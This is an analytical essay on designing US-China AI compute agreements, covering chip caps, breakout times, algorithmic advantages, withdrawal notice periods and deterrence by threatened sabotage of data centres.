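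The same post gives a 50 per cent chance that an international slowdown would break down or seriously degrade within its first ten years, so the parties would have to expect a real crisis over the switches. Making the shutdown reversible could limit the damage from mistakes. Chips that stop because a government has withheld its approval can run again the next day if it grants approval, unlike chips that a switch has permanently disabled. A state could then reasonably act on weaker evidence, though it might also be tempted to act more often.

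In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Zvi describes the mutual destruction of chips as a version of MAIM (mutual assured AI malfunction), the idea that states deter each other's AI projects by threatening sabotage. Plan A differs in that the parties agree beforehand on what each may destroy.

As the economy comes to rely on these chips, threatening to destroy them would also threaten hospitals, banks and everyone's work. *Five counterintuitive insights* suggests that the reserves could include huge numbers of specialised chips that run only approved, safer models. This is a good solution, because chips that can't train a new model don't shorten anybody's breakout time, unless the approved models are good enough at AI research to help build their successors. These chips would matter most to the side with more users to serve, which is probably A.

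Most of the necessary devices don't exist yet. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that monitoring and control devices built into chips would take two to five years to develop if they had to withstand a capable state that feared being caught. Less secure versions might take months. Scher and colleagues had seen no significant progress since that estimate, but thought engineers could add such devices to existing chips within one or two years if the chips were already tracked. Astral Codex Ten also allows one to two years for Plan A's monitoring technology. Friedman thinks it unrealistic to go from immature prototypes to worldwide enforcement in about three years. MIRI's working paper *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (June 2026) proposes a system that engineers could add quickly to existing data centres. It also asks researchers whether they agree on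 the objectives and the threats to guard against, which suggests the work is at an early stage.

Consolidation can begin before the devices are ready. Scher and colleagues would begin with inspectors on site and have operators turn off any chips the inspectors couldn't check. This would make secret work at declared sites much harder. But A's own staff would control the power and could restore it on the day A left the agreement.

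## Correcting for algorithms and talent under equal chip caps

The caps worked out so far assume that A and B need the same amount of computation to reach the forbidden capability. If A's developers have better methods, each of A's chips does more than each of B's, and A could reach the capability sooner under a common cap.

Suppose both states keep 100,000 chips, and B needs a million chip-months of computing while A needs only a third as much. A finishes its computing in 3.3 months instead of 10 and, with one month of set-up, breaks out in 4.3 months. B still needs 13 months. The other parties need four months to respond to an open breakout, so if A breaks out they have only about ten days to spare. To bring A back to 13 months, the agreement would have to cut A's cap to about 28,000 chips.

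Better methods also make hidden chips more dangerous. With equal methods, A could hide up to about 167,000 chips and the others would still act in time. With a threefold advantage, that limit falls to about 56,000, or one in every 90 of A's original five million.

### Where an advantage comes from

The earlier estimates counted talent only as a way to shorten set-up. But a strong team also needs less computation, for several reasons, and inspectors would find some of them much easier to see than others. The entries in this table are rough judgements:

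| Source of A's advantage | Can B see it? | How fast does it spread? | Could a treaty count it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published methods | Yes | Within months | No need, since everyone has them |
| Unpublished methods | Hardly | At once if someone leaks them, otherwise when rivals rediscover them | No |
| Engineers' practical skill | Partly, from who works where | Slowly, as people move or train others | It could count people but not skill |
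| Stored models | Only released ones | At once if someone publishes or steals them | Only the copies that A declares |
| Training data and practice environments | Hardly | Slowly, because the collections are large | It could count their size but not their value |

Published methods can be very valuable without giving anyone a lasting advantage. The transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2, according to an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite. Google's researchers published it, so everyone gained. If A alone had found an equally large improvement and kept it secret, A would break out from the common cap in 2.4 months.

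Practical skill is harder to write down, and Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people could contribute to the research they want to restrict. But a country can develop such people at home. More than half of the researchers behind DeepSeek's R1 model never left China to study or work, according to a Stanford analysis that Ostrovsky (2026) reports in *6 Graphs That Show Where the U.S. Leads China on AI*.

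A stored model saves a state computation it has already done, much as Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent saves it enrichment work. If A's best stored model saves it half of the remaining computation, A's breakout time under the common cap falls from 4.3 months to 2.7. A can also use the model to write code, produce training data and help with research. Models are easier to hide than chips, which fill buildings, because even a model made of trillions of numbers fits on a few disks.

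Practice environments are simulated tasks, such as repairing faulty programs, in which a model is scored on its attempts. A large library of them takes a lot of work to build and is too big for anyone to memorize, so it spreads more slowly than a clever idea. In Plan A, the AI Futures Project's scenario, the governments would therefore steer companies towards this kind of progress.

### How far Chinese models trail American ones

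Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier of its capability index since 2023 has been American, and that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average. The gap has ranged from four to 14 months.

Estimates for individual models in 2026 are similar. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the US government, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. DeepSeek had presented the model as roughly equal to much newer American ones. CAISI also tested GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, and found its hacking abilities similar to those of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from February. Zvi estimates in *GLM-5.2 Is The New Best Open Model* that GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind on its core tasks, not counting Anthropic's strongest class of models.

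The gap may now be growing. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Tom's Hardware, late November) reported an Epoch AI estimate that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 trails Claude Opus 5.5 by six to seven months. The article suggested that the gap could reach nine months as Chinese laboratories lose access to rented chips and American ones get better at stopping rivals from copying their models. CAISI also sees a widening gap, but The Decoder notes that an independent index showed a steady one and that CAISI, as a US government body, probably has its own agenda.

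Other reports put the gap close to zero. Stanford's 2026 AI Index called it "effectively closed", with the best American model ahead by 2.7 per cent in March, according to Business Today (2026). In October the state-owned China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at about 3 per cent. A small difference in score can represent many months of work, so these claims conflict with larger estimates less than they seem to. In December 2025 DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 144.6 on Epoch AI's index, only 5 per cent below OpenAI's GPT-5.2, but American models had already passed that score by April 2025.

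Percentages also depend heavily on the test. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 ranked third in July and ninth by September on the index kept by Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). By late November the best Chinese model scored 47 and the best American one 65, though the company had changed its tests in the meantime. Measuring the gap in months avoids some of this trouble, but two models rarely have the same score, so the analyst has to compare the Chinese model with the American one just above it, the one just below it, or a line fitted through all of them. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 prefers the fitted line.

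All of these comparisons use models that outsiders can test. An agreement would also have to deal with models that a company has trained but not released, and a rival can only guess about those.

### Whether the lag comes from better methods

A lag of seven months doesn't mean that American developers get more out of each chip, because they also use many more chips. Epoch AI's data from 2025 even points the other way:

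| Model | Country | Released | Estimated training computation (FLOP) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | China | January | 4.0 × 10^24 | 139.3 |
| Grok 3 | United States | February | 3.5 × 10^26 | 138.7 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | China | July | 4.8 × 10^24 | 145.3 |
| Grok 4 | United States | July | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147.4 |
| gpt-oss-120B | United States | August | 4.9 × 10^24 | 139.6 |
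| GPT-5 | United States | August | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150.0 |

DeepSeek-R1 matched Grok 3 with almost 90 times less computation. Alibaba's Qwen3 beat OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B using about as much computation. If these figures reflected only differences in methods, China would be more efficient, and equal caps would favour it.

The figures probably reflect several other factors. Epoch AI labels its estimates for Grok 4 and GPT-5 as speculative. Grok's developer, xAI, seems to have used far more computation than it needed, since GPT-5 did better than Grok 4 with about an eighth as much. The figures also exclude the computation that went into any American models that a Chinese model learned from.

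That last omission matters if distillation is common. The Korea Times reports that on 8 September the FBI and two other American agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious and targeted" copying from advanced American models. Several leading Chinese laboratories deny that their progress depends on it, according to Tom's Hardware. Lennart Heim, an AI policy researcher, told Ostrovsky that he would expect a bigger gap without distillation. Observers disagree even about a single company, Z.ai. Zvi describes its GLM-5.2 as distilled from Claude, while Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* says the simplest explanation for how such a small model can match the leading public American ones is that Z.ai is very good at its job.

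Both could be true, but they have different consequences for an agreement. Skill would help China in a breakout, but copying couldn't take it past the best existing model.

Estimates of algorithmic progress are no more certain. Scher and colleagues estimate that algorithms improve threefold each year. At that rate, a one-year lead gives the threefold advantage assumed in the example, and a seven-month lead gives a 1.9-fold advantage. The differences between developers in Epoch AI's data are much larger. Progress is also uneven. Qwen3's score rose by about six points between April and July 2025 with no change in its estimated training computation, so a treaty body that monitored only computation would have missed the improvement.

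If the whole lead came from better methods, and these improved threefold a year, A's position would be:

| A's lead over B | Computation A needs, as a share of B's | A's breakout time with 100,000 chips | A's cap for a 13-month breakout time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 per cent | 11 months | 83,000 |
| 4 months | 69 per cent | 7.9 months | 58,000 |
| 7 months | 53 per cent | 6.3 months | 44,000 |
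| 9 months | 44 per cent | 5.4 months | 37,000 |
| 14 months | 28 per cent | 3.8 months | 23,000 |

The annual rate at which methods improve matters about as much as the length of the lead. For a seven-month lead, A's cap would be 56,000 if methods improved twofold a year and 33,000 if they improved fivefold.

### Tighter caps, research limits and deleted models

A lower cap for the leader is the simplest correction, but the parties would have to agree on a number that nobody can measure. The cap would also go out of date as data and algorithms improved. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) points out that any ceiling on computation has this weakness.

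Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research as well. Under their draft, developers could use only approved methods in medium-sized training runs, and an unfamiliar method there would be evidence that someone had done banned research. Governments would also interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and use their intelligence services. They call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea", but see no other way to stop capabilities from improving while the chips stay fixed. They also worry that approaches to AI other than today's neural networks might need so little computation that chip limits wouldn't constrain them.

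Research limits would mostly keep the gap from widening. A would still have the methods it had when it signed, so equal breakout times would also require a lower chip cap for A. Research limits are much harder to check than a chip count. Runs below 10^22 FLOP need no approval, and experiments that small might produce a good idea.

The parties could also delete their strongest stored models, but this would reduce A's advantage less than it might seem, because A could replace them with open-weight models, which anyone can download. Since January 2026, the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, according to Epoch AI. If A switched to the best open model, it would lose roughly four months of progress, plus whatever lead its unreleased models had. Tom's Hardware reports that the best open model in late November was Chinese, so the United States would bear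 most of the loss.

Inspectors could watch a company erase a model without knowing whether someone had kept a copy, and the engineers would still know how they had trained it. Deletion makes most sense for an unreleased model that could do much of the work of AI research, because nobody could download a replacement. Scher and colleagues argue that once such a model exists, governments have to control how people use it as well as what they train, which requires more intrusive checks.

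### Publishing the methods

Plan A takes the opposite approach to secrecy. Under what the AI Futures Project calls total research transparency, almost anything a researcher at a leading company could see, everyone could see, and anyone could pay to run the same experiments. The models themselves would stay secret, along with customers' data and some of the training data. If A has to publish the methods behind its threefold advantage, B gets the advantage too:

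| | A, 100,000 chips | B, 100,000 chips | B, 50,000 hidden chips | C, 5,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's methods stay secret | 4.3 months | 13 months | 23 months | over 16 years |
| A publishes its methods | 4.3 months | 6.3 months | 9.7 months | about 6 years |

A's head start falls from almost nine months to two, without anyone having to measure A's advantage or negotiate a lower cap for A. But the gap narrows because B gets faster, and everybody else gets faster too. B's covert margin with 50,000 hidden chips falls from 16 months to less than three. To restore breakout times of 13 months, the parties would have to cut the caps to 28,000 chips for A and 33,000 for B, and B's hidden chips would then outnumber its legal ones.

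Publishing the research could also make its risks easier to judge. Planned Obsolescence, a blog whose writer works at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes how hard it is to do this from outside. METR had to decide in advance which questions to put to the companies. Lawyers and press officers reviewed the answers, and for months only a small group at METR could discuss them. If everyone could see the research, outsiders could find problems they hadn't thought to ask about, and rival companies, which have the expertise and a motive, could point out violations. Companies would also have less reason to race for a better algorithm if their competitors would see it immediately.

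The AI Futures Project accepts that publication would help covert projects. It guesses, very roughly, that about two-thirds of algorithmic progress would leak to them under full transparency, about half if researchers worked inside guarded sites and only edited reports came out, and about a seventh if the researchers couldn't leave. It still prefers publication, because it fears bad regulation more than covert projects and doubts that anyone can keep ideas from a determined state for long. It also wants to slow the discovery of new methods, so that less can leak, and it expects a hidden project to fail mainly for lack of chips.

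Whether that last argument works depends on W. Suppose China had 250,000 hidden chips, and publication cut the computation it needed by two-thirds. If the forbidden capability takes 10^27 FLOP, China's breakout time falls from seven months to just over four, which is too short for anyone to detect a secret project and respond. If it takes 10^29 FLOP, the time falls from about 34 years to 11, which still leaves enough time to do both.

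Some critics of Plan A want to restrict the spread of AI knowledge, much as governments restrict the details of nuclear weapons. They fear that researchers who talk freely will eventually publish a method efficient enough to produce superintelligence on modest hardware, and that nobody could take it back. Defenders reply that if the American and Chinese governments inspected each other's laboratories, both would know any secret method and could still use it in secret. Restrictions would also make it harder for the public to judge whether a system was safe. The critics are right that secrecy would keep the method from everyone else, but it would do little to protect the two governments from each other.

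Publication seems unlikely in any case. It would mean forcing some of the world's most powerful companies to reveal valuable trade secrets and asking the United States to give up much of its lead over China. Planned Obsolescence supports the idea but expects a more limited system in which outside auditors inspect the companies.

### Why the leader hides its advantage and the rival exaggerates it

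Admitting to a threefold advantage would cut A's cap from 100,000 chips to 28,000, while hiding it would let A keep the chips and be able to break out in 4.3 months. A company that has spent billions on its methods also has commercial reasons to keep them secret. A can't prove how good a method is without showing it to someone, and an engineer who has seen it can often reproduce it.

B knows that A would deny having an advantage whether or not it had one, so B can't learn anything from the denial. B can see that A's released models are seven months ahead but can't tell how much of that lead comes from A's extra chips. A cautious planner in B would attribute the whole lead to better methods and demand that A's cap be 44,000 chips. If A in fact had no advantage, that cap would give A a breakout time of almost 24 months and B a head start of 11 months, so A's government might well see the demand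 as a trick.

An American planner could make the same mistake in the other direction by taking Epoch AI's comparison of R1 and Grok 3 at face value and concluding that China needed about a ninetieth of the computation. With 100,000 chips, B would then break out in just over three months. Each government could sincerely believe that its own side was less efficient, and each would ask for the other to get the lower cap.

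A supervised contest might help. Each side would train a model from scratch at a neutral site, with the same chips and data. But either side could hold back its best methods, so the results would show only the least that each could do.

Negotiators may do better to choose a cap that is tolerable across a range of guesses about A's advantage. If they assumed a twofold advantage, A's cap would be about 42,000 chips. If A actually had no advantage, it would need 25 months to break out, which is more caution than B requires. If its advantage were threefold, it would need nine months, and the others would still have two months to spare after detecting a secret project and responding. But a secret discovery as good as the transformer would defeat this cap, because A would then need only a little over four months. That is a strong reason to combine the cap with limits on research.

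## Keeping an agreement stable while breakout times shift

Caps can give two states equal breakout times on signing day, but those times can become unequal within months. Suppose A and B both need 13 months to break out at first. A keeps its cap of 83,000 chips, while the agreement lets B add 5,000 chips a month for civilian use. If no chips wear out and neither state's methods improve, A still needs 13 months two years later, but B needs only 7.5.

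| Months after signing | B's chips | B's breakout time | B's head start over A | B's margin if it cheats in secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 13 months | none | 6 months |
| 6 | 130,000 | 10.7 months | 2.3 months | 3.7 months |
| 12 | 160,000 | 9.3 months | 3.8 months | 2.3 months |
| 24 | 220,000 | 7.5 months | 5.5 months | 0.5 months |

As before, the margins assume the worst case, that B can secretly use every chip it has. B's breakout time falls fastest at the start, when adding 5,000 chips increases its stock by the largest percentage. After 30 months the margin is zero, even though B has followed every rule. A's leaders can work this out on signing day, so they have to ask whether it would be better to act before then.

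### Why a declining party may act early

War destroys things that both sides value, so two states should usually prefer a settlement that reflects who would probably win. One reason they sometimes fail to reach one, according to Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), is the commitment problem, in which a state that will be stronger later can't bind itself now to keep a bargain. Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) developed the argument and showed that the commitment problem can cause a war even if neither side is mistaken about the other's strength.

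In a simplified example, suppose everything in dispute between A and B is worth 1. A has a 50 per cent chance of winning a conflict today but only a 20 per cent chance in two years, and each side loses 0.1 by fighting, whoever wins. A can therefore expect 0.4 from fighting today. If A waits, B can expect 0.7 from fighting and will accept no settlement that gives it less. That leaves A with at most 0.3, so A does better by fighting now.

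B would like to prevent this, since a conflict today is worth only 0.4 to B as well. Both would do better if B gave A 0.45 permanently and kept 0.55. But A knows that B could get 0.7 in two years and that nothing would hold B to its offer, so A fights.

If the shift happens all at once, the declining party gains by acting now when:

fall in its chance of winning > its own cost of conflict + the rival's cost

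In the example, A's chance falls by 0.3 and the costs add up to 0.2. If B's growth reduced A's chance only to 0.35, the fall would be 0.15 and A would wait.

The speed of the shift matters because B can make concessions while it is still growing. Suppose a quarter of the value in dispute comes before the shift is complete, and B lets A have all of it. Waiting is then worth up to 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.3, or about 0.48, to A, and A prefers to wait. If the shift is so quick that only a tenth of the value comes before it is complete, waiting is worth at most 0.37, and A attacks.

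For an AI agreement, the conflict could be a strike on data centres or an open race. If both governments think a race would be dangerous, the costs of conflict on the right-hand side of the formula rise, and the agreement can survive larger shifts. A cheap cyberattack that might delay B by a year lowers those costs. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon doubts that AI could defeat a nuclear deterrent. If he is right, a declining nuclear power has less to lose by waiting, which limits the left-hand side.

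### Shifts that the other side can't see

States usually choose to become stronger, for example by building weapons or factories. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro's *Known Unknowns* (2014) argues that this shouldn't lead to war if A can see what B is building, because B gains nothing by building factories that A would attack over, and A will tolerate factories that aren't worth a war. War becomes possible when A can't tell whether B is building. B may then build in the hope of going unnoticed, and A may attack on a mistaken suspicion, as the United States did when it invaded Iraq in 2003.

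If A thinks there is a probability q that B is secretly building, A gains by attacking roughly when q times the fall in A's chance of winning that the secret project would cause is greater than the combined costs. With the numbers above, A would have to be more than two-thirds sure that B is building. If the project would reduce A's chance of winning to zero, a probability of 40 per cent would be enough.

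By this reasoning, 5,000 chips a month that the treaty allows are less dangerous than 5,000 a month from a hidden factory, because A could have refused to allow them and can plan for them. A might still regret having agreed, especially after a change of government, but it would lose less by leaving the agreement than by attacking B. Japan, for example, gave notice that it was leaving the naval treaty when it no longer accepted the ratio.

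### Maturing factories and compounding leads

Growth in China's chip production could shorten its breakout time enough to worry the United States. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario, Huawei would make about 15 million H100-equivalents in 2030. Adding these to the five million now in China would cut China's breakout time from 23 months to eight, if the forbidden capability takes 10^29 FLOP. The American head start would shrink from 19 months to about four if the American chip stock stayed the same.

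New chip factories are hard to hide, but an existing factory can raise its yield, the share of its chips that work, without outsiders noticing. If SMIC raised its estimated 7-nanometre yield from 26 per cent to TSMC's 90, it would produce about three and a half times as many working chips without putting up a building that satellites could photograph. Inspectors would have to count finished chips, and an American planner who doubted their count would be in the situation that Debs and Monteiro describe.

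Rendall and colleagues add that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan, the source of many advanced chips, more likely to end in war. A state that feared falling behind in chips might decide to act there.

A leader's advantage can also grow while everyone's chips stay fixed. Suppose A and B keep their caps of 83,000 and 100,000 chips, but A's methods improve threefold a year and B's only twofold, perhaps because A's best permitted models help with its research. After one year, A can break out in five months and B in eight. After two years, they need 2.3 and 5.5 months. A's head start stays at about three months because set-up makes up a growing share of each breakout, but A's margin has fallen to −4.7 months and B's to −1.5.

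B is now the declining party, and it can't see why, since A's methods are secret. Secret methods are probably more dangerous than a factory, because B can't point to anything that breaks the agreement and A can't easily prove that its methods have stopped improving. But B might not notice its decline at all, in which case it would have no reason to attack.

### Whether a leader can promise not to use its lead

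A leader could try to reassure the other side by promising not to exploit its advantage. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could make such a promise believable if AI gave it an overwhelming lead. Rival countries fear that the United States would use that lead to threaten their survival, which the paper calls "trampling."

The promise is hard to believe for two reasons. A more powerful United States might behave differently, because a penalty that looks large today could be trivial to a country whose economy had grown enormously through AI. A government's intentions can also change, which Patell and Guest call the type shift problem. New leaders take office, and the same leaders may become more aggressive once dominance is within reach.

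A government can commit itself by making a public promise, so that breaking it would damage its reputation. But an aggressive government could make the same promise, wait until it had the advantage and then break it. The promise would reassure others only if the penalty for breaking it were larger than an aggressive government's gain. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary if the United States seemed to benefit. Other states usually punish a broken promise in later dealings, but a dominant United States might not need their cooperation.

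Patell and Guest are more hopeful about cases where the rival is uncertain. China might doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is about to get one, or that the United States would use it to trample China. If China gave each of these an independent 50 per cent probability, it would see a one-in-eight chance of being trampled. Convincing China that the last probability was only 25 per cent would halve the overall chance. The United States would only have to reduce China's fear until an attack no longer seemed worthwhile, not prove that it was harmless. Its promise not to trample China would also need to last only until China caught up or the situation changed in some other way.

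Actions that made trampling difficult or impossible would be more convincing than words. Patell and Guest call these foreclosure guarantees. The strongest versions depend on technology that doesn't exist yet. Rendall and colleagues mention that advanced AI might let countries make binding commitments, which would solve the problem, but only after the most dangerous period had begun.

An American government that promised restraint would also have to show some control over its AI companies, because China may treat their abilities as part of American state power. Chinese military researchers viewed Google DeepMind this way after its AlphaGo program beat the best human players at the board game Go, according to a study that Patell and Guest quote.

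Caps would make restraint easier to promise because they leave a smaller lead to exploit. If A has 83,000 chips and inspectors in its data centres, B doesn't have to rely entirely on A's good intentions. Restraint is therefore worth adding to the caps, but it would not work well in place of them.

### Chips and techniques that pile up

Plan A, the AI Futures Project's scenario, would let the stock of chips grow while holding AI capabilities back. Tom Davidson, writing for Forethought, compares this to halting a fire outside a city and then filling the city with dry tinder. The fire stands for an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems quickly improve themselves by doing AI research. The stock of chips would grow a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as many chips make an intelligence explosion about five times faster. An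 explosion that would have taken a year would therefore take about two weeks if the deal collapsed in 2033 (25 times faster) and less than a day if it collapsed in 2040 (about 600 times faster).

Unused techniques would accumulate as well. The countries in the deal would ban the published methods they judged too dangerous, and a state that broke the deal could start using all the banned methods at once. More and more countries and companies would also have enough chips to try this.

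In the running example, if A and B had each accumulated a hundred times as many chips as their caps allow, A's computing would take under four days instead of 12 months, and B's about three days instead of ten months. Their breakout times would then be little more than their set-up times of one and three months. Each would know that the other could move that fast, which would give both a reason to go first.

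A reader who commented on Forethought's post objected that the speed-ups are too large, because more chips won't shorten an experiment that has to run for a week. This is a good objection to the estimate that a year of progress would take less than a day. But even if the true speed-up in 2040 were a tenth of Davidson's figure, a year of progress would take about six days, far less than the four months the other parties have to respond in the running example.

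In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project agrees that a race after a collapse would be faster, with perhaps ten or a hundred times more computing power. His answer is the plan's threat to destroy the new data centres. Countries would also limit economic growth to one doubling a year by capping and trading computing power. In *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, the group rejects Krier's objections but calls Davidson's criticism constructive.

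Davidson had already considered the threat to destroy data centres and has three doubts about it. The other side might take days to detect a violation, and the violator might take more days to stop, by which time it could have copied its models and methods elsewhere. He worries most that the other side might not carry out the threat, because the fear of retaliation that stops each side from firing in nuclear deterrence could here stop each side from punishing a violation. If the United States broke the deal and China destroyed the American data centres, China would lose its own in return. To prevent quick rebuilding, both would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the physical economy.

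China would also lose ground in relative terms. Davidson gives the planned shares of the world's computing power in 2040 as 35 per cent for the United States and 20 per cent for China. The reserves that would survive are split 80 to 8. Carrying out the threat would therefore cut China's computing power from more than half of America's to a tenth of it. But it would also leave the United States with far fewer chips and so slow its project enormously. A Chinese government that feared losing control of AI might accept this, while one that mainly feared losing the race would probably keep its data centres and try to catch up. It follows, as Davidson concludes, that the deal depends on both governments continuing to believe that a fast intelligence explosion is too dangerous for anyone.

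He suggests the opposite order, at least at first: stop building chips and chip factories, and let capabilities grow slowly through better methods. Governments could add chips later if this went badly, but they would find it very hard to destroy chips that had become valuable. He accepts two serious drawbacks. Larger models may be safer than more efficient ones because people can more easily read their reasoning, and better methods leak to secret projects more easily than chips do.

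Debs and Monteiro's argument is another reason for caution about Davidson's alternative, because growth through methods would replace a shift that both sides can see with one that neither can measure. He is probably right that a large stock of chips is harder to undo, but a limit on chips would have to be paired with strong monitoring of research.

He also objects that Plan A would strengthen China, which would nearly catch up in chips and gain access to the published methods. If the deal then collapsed and the data centres survived, China would be much more likely to win the race than it is now. He would prefer a plan that kept more of the present balance, but such a plan would preserve the American head start that China fears.

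### Limiting factories and growth

A draft treaty on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, treats chip-making equipment more strictly than chips. Parties could normally sell each other AI chips, but sales of the machines that make them would not be allowed by default. The notes to the draft explain that chips last only a few years, while a factory can keep making them for many more. A country could join the treaty, build up a chip industry and then withdraw.

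In the running example, if chips last five years, a single sale of 100,000 chips to B is worthless after that time, but a factory making 5,000 a month eventually supports a stock of 300,000. That stock would give B a breakout time of 6.3 months for as long as the factory runs. The rule can't do much about factories that already exist, though, and China would see it as a way to keep its industry behind. In return, the draft lets members make and own monitored chips without other states acting against them.

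Limiting growth for both parties is simpler and more even-handed. The table shows the position after two years under several rules, again with no improvement in methods:

| Rule | A's breakout time | B's breakout time | Smaller secret margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| B adds 5,000 chips a month, A adds none | 13 months | 7.5 months | 0.5 months |
| Same, but A may add chips to match B's breakout time | 7.5 months | 7.5 months | 0.5 months |
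| Both add 5,000 a month | 5.9 months | 7.5 months | −1.1 months |
| Both add 1,000 a month | 10.3 months | 11.1 months | 3.3 months |
| Both only replace worn-out chips | 13 months | 13 months | 6 months |

If both parties grow by 5,000 a month, the result is worse than if only B grows, because A ends up with the shorter breakout time. At 1,000 a month, more than half of the original margin is left after two years, so the parties have time to renegotiate.

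Some critics of Plan A would go further and dismantle the chip supply chain. One argued in the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement that rebuilding it would take 10 to 20 years, so a collapse of the agreement would be much less frightening. One of the scenario's writers replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but worried mainly that a secret project with 100,000 chips would matter more if nobody else had many. According to Zvi, the AI Futures Project also expects a complete shutdown to be unstable, and thinks an agreement needs some progress and a share of the gains to keep people's support.

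Slowing everything down may have another drawback. In the same collection as Fearon's essay, Sarah Kreps argues that the main danger is the long period before very powerful AI arrives, when nobody is sure what it can do and governments may miscalculate. An agreement that slows development would lengthen that period. But inspections and declared chips would give governments better information than they have in a race, and the agreement would give them more time to correct a mistake.

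### Caps that follow breakout time

An agreement could fix a target breakout time instead of a number of chips, and recalculate each party's cap whenever conditions changed. If both states' methods became three times as efficient in a year, the caps for a 13-month breakout time would fall by two-thirds. After a second such year, the caps would be about 9,000 chips for A and 11,000 for B. Companies would lose less than these figures suggest if the better methods also let each chip serve more customers, but owners would still have to retire most of their chips every year.

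The target should be a fixed breakout time, because under a rule that only kept A and B equal, as in the second row of the table, both could drift towards a breakout time of a few weeks.

Inspectors can't measure methods, so at every recalculation the parties would again dispute who was hiding or exaggerating an advantage. They could avoid this by agreeing on a cruder index, which would lower every cap by a fixed percentage each year to allow for better methods and adjust the caps further only for chips and factory output that inspectors have counted. If methods improved faster than the agreed rate, breakout times would still shorten, but more slowly than under a fixed cap.

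Reviews would have to be frequent for the index to work. In the example where B adds 5,000 chips a month, its breakout time shortens by a month in a little over two months. A register updated every 90 days, as in the draft by Scher and colleagues, would record the change after B's breakout time had shortened by 1.3 months. Governments could hardly renegotiate a treaty that often, so the adjustment would have to be automatic unless the parties agreed otherwise.

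Larger reviews bring back the commitment problem, because a party that has grown stronger since signing can demand better terms. Each side's bargaining power then depends heavily on what happens if they can't agree. The side that would win a race has more power if the agreement ends by default, while the side that benefits from the old caps has more if they continue. Finke proposes that an agreement last five years while a new organisation works out when AI development could safely resume. If the parties don't accept the organisation's conditions, they can extend the agreement by two years or end it.

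A fixed end date also gives everyone a deadline to prepare for. Finke points out that developers who expect no renewal could spend the last years getting ready to race. Critics of the Iran deal made a similar complaint about its expiry dates. Keeping the caps in force until the parties agreed to change them would avoid a deadline, but states would be more reluctant to sign.

### How much notice a departing state should give

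Finke recommends letting a state withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. This is meant for a case where a country outside the agreement, once far behind, gets enough chips for a training run at the agreed limit and starts building a data centre. The members would then need to be free to stay ahead of it. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, so four months' notice would let them leave in time.

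That is shorter than the notice most treaties require. In a study Finke cites, only about 28 per cent of 86 international agreements have notice periods shorter than four months. New START, the last American–Russian treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, required three months. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons requires 12, and a state can't leave while it is in an armed conflict. Finke would include no withdrawal clause if no outsider could catch up.

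A four-month notice period suits the problem Finke considers, but we can't infer from it how much warning the members need about each other. Suppose A still had its original five million chips and could break out in 1.2 months. If A gave notice and obeyed the rules until the notice expired, the others would have 5.2 months before A broke out. They need four months to respond, so the margin would be 1.2 months. If A ignored the notice period, the margin would be −2.8 months, as before. If A had only 83,000 chips, it would need 13 months to break out after leaving, and the exact notice period would matter much less.

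A longer notice period protects members from each other but leaves them exposed to the outsider. The parties could require 12 months' notice, as in MIRI's draft, from a state leaving for its own reasons, but let all members raise the training limit together, under inspection, if an outsider came close to it. The joint increase resembles Schelling's idea that disarmed states could agree to rearm together in a crisis. Members would have to agree in advance on what evidence of an outsider's project would justify raising the limit, because a member that wanted to start racing early could claim to have found one.

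## Relying on the threat of sabotage when breakout times stay unequal

If the parties can't agree on caps, or the caps fail as conditions change, the slower state may still be able to stop the faster one by sabotaging its AI project. In March 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then CEO of the data company Scale AI, argued that great powers would threaten such sabotage even without an agreement. They called the result mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM).

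### What Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed

The United States and China would each threaten the other's AI projects. Each would act if it saw a rival project as a danger to its own survival, either because the rival might use a superintelligence to dominate everyone else or because it might lose control of one. Responses would start with covert interference and could escalate to open cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and, at the extreme, attacks on targets unrelated to AI.

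Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that states can already threaten sabotage. Intelligence services routinely spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it. The largest AI data centres are hard to put underground because they are so big and give off so much heat. Most laboratories have weak security, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. A developer could fix some of these weaknesses, but only by spending time and money that its competitors were spending on better models.

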